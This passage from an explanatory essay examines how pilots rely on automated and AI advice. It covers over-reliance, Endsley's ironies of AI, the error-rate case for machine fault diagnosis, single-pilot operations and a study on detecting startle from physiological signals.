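A more recent experiment suggests that the form of the advice matters. Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots decide where to divert a flight. They compared a system that recommended an airport with one that supported them continuously as the situation developed. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster with both kinds of help. However, pilots usually have minutes to choose an airport, so the result may not carry over to a fault just after take-off.

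EASA expects over-reliance to grow as systems become more reliable and more common. As systems move from assisting pilots to cooperating and then collaborating with them, it thinks pilots will become more likely to act on wrong advice without examining it. This prediction is consistent with Bainbridge's argument that skills deteriorate when people rarely use them.

### Endsley's ironies and the case for machine diagnosis

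Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on how operators keep track of a situation, extended Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She argues that AI repeats the old problems and adds new ones, because it takes over mental tasks as well as physical ones. The more capable and adaptive a system is, the harder it is for people to understand it, recognise its limits and compensate for its mistakes. Natural-sounding communication can make it even harder to judge how far to trust the system. Yet she thinks current AI is still not intelligent enough for many of the jobs people want to give it.

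Her point about intelligence is the most likely to become outdated, because AI is improving quickly. Her other points do not depend on how intelligent the system is. A system that is right 99 times in 100 gives its user little practice in spotting errors, and a more accurate system gives even less.

The best reply to Endsley is that pilots set a low standard for diagnosing faults. In the accidents and experiments described earlier, they often failed to find the cause even when the aircraft had the necessary data. On Turkish Airlines 1951 and the MAX flights, for example, two sensors of the same kind plainly disagreed. Unlike a pilot, a computer can compare every sensor many times a second and is not disrupted by a loud noise.

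This strongly supports automatic diagnosis but only partly supports machine learning, because a simple comparison of two sensors would have caught both of those faults. A learned system would be most useful for patterns that engineers cannot easily write down, such as a combination of small deviations across several systems. Real examples of such faults are rare, so developers would have to train it largely on simulated ones, and they can simulate only faults they have thought of.

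A diagnostic system could be well worth having even if it were sometimes wrong. Suppose crews choose the right procedure 80 percent of the time on their own, and the system is right 95 percent of the time. If crews always followed the system when it was right and caught half of its errors, they would go wrong in 2.5 percent of cases instead of 20 percent.

It would still not justify the hypothetical airliner with one trim sensor, which needs a failure rate of no more than one in 10,000. Meeting that rate would require the system to be wrong no more than once in 1,000 cases and crews to catch nine out of ten of its errors. Crews are unlikely to do so well if the system tends to be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations that confuse them. Better diagnosis therefore strengthens the case for having a machine help the crew, but doesn't change the case for limiting the trim function.

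### What if there is only one pilot?

Some manufacturers would like AI to replace part of the crew. EASA's example of a collaborative Level 2 system is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single human pilot and talks with them in ordinary language. The agency expects anyone who replaces a person with such a system to review the crew's procedures, so that cross-checking is at least as effective as between two people.

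That may be a demanding standard. If two pilots each had an independent 80 percent chance of noticing a wrong diagnosis, both would miss it 4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one pilot alone. Real pilots are not independent, because they look at similar displays and influence each other, so the benefit is smaller. But a virtual co-pilot that made the diagnosis could hardly check it independently.

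An EASA research project that reported in 2025 examined letting one airline pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rested. It concluded that, with present cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, the loss of cross-checking and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up. Grogginess would make diagnosis harder, and a pilot called back from rest, like the captain of Air France 447, has also missed how the trouble began.

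The conclusion applies to today's cockpits, and better automation could change it. But the designer would have to show what happens when the automation itself causes the problem and only one tired pilot is there to recognise it.

### Can a machine tell that a pilot is startled?

A computer that could detect when a pilot was startled or surprised might simplify the displays or hold back less urgent messages until the pilot recovered. Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, tested whether machine learning could detect these states. They used recordings of heart activity, blood flow, breathing and skin conductance from 34 people doing a desktop task that imitates some of the demands of flying. Half heard a 100-decibel noise, and the other half saw a sudden reverse-video effect on their screen.

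The best results came from training a separate classifier on each signal and letting them vote.

| What the classifiers had to distinguish | Length of recording used | Best average accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle from surprise | 10 seconds | 85.7% | 50% |
| Startle from a normal state | 3 seconds | 88.8% | 50% |
| Surprise from a normal state | 7 seconds | 89.6% | 50% |
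| All three states | 3 seconds | 74.9% | 33.3% |

These figures are promising for a first attempt, but probably too high. Sharma and colleagues had only 17 recordings of each state and set aside a fifth of the data for testing. That left about seven recordings to test whether the method could tell startle from surprise, so one error changes the accuracy by 14 percentage points. They also compared several methods and recording lengths, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. None of the participants had flown an aircraft, and the analysis took place afterwards, not in real time.

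False alarms would be a bigger obstacle in an airliner. If the classifiers in the surprise test misjudged both states at the same rate, they would mistake a normal state for surprise about one time in ten. Checking a pilot every seven seconds would then produce about 50 false alarms an hour. A useful detector would need a far lower false-alarm rate, since a pilot may fly for hundreds of hours without a serious surprise.

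The classifiers would need seven seconds to gather enough data to recognise surprise, but designers have assumed that a pilot completes the whole response in four. An alert pilot may also have the wrong explanation without being surprised. The Turkish Airlines crew, for example, expected their engines to be idling.
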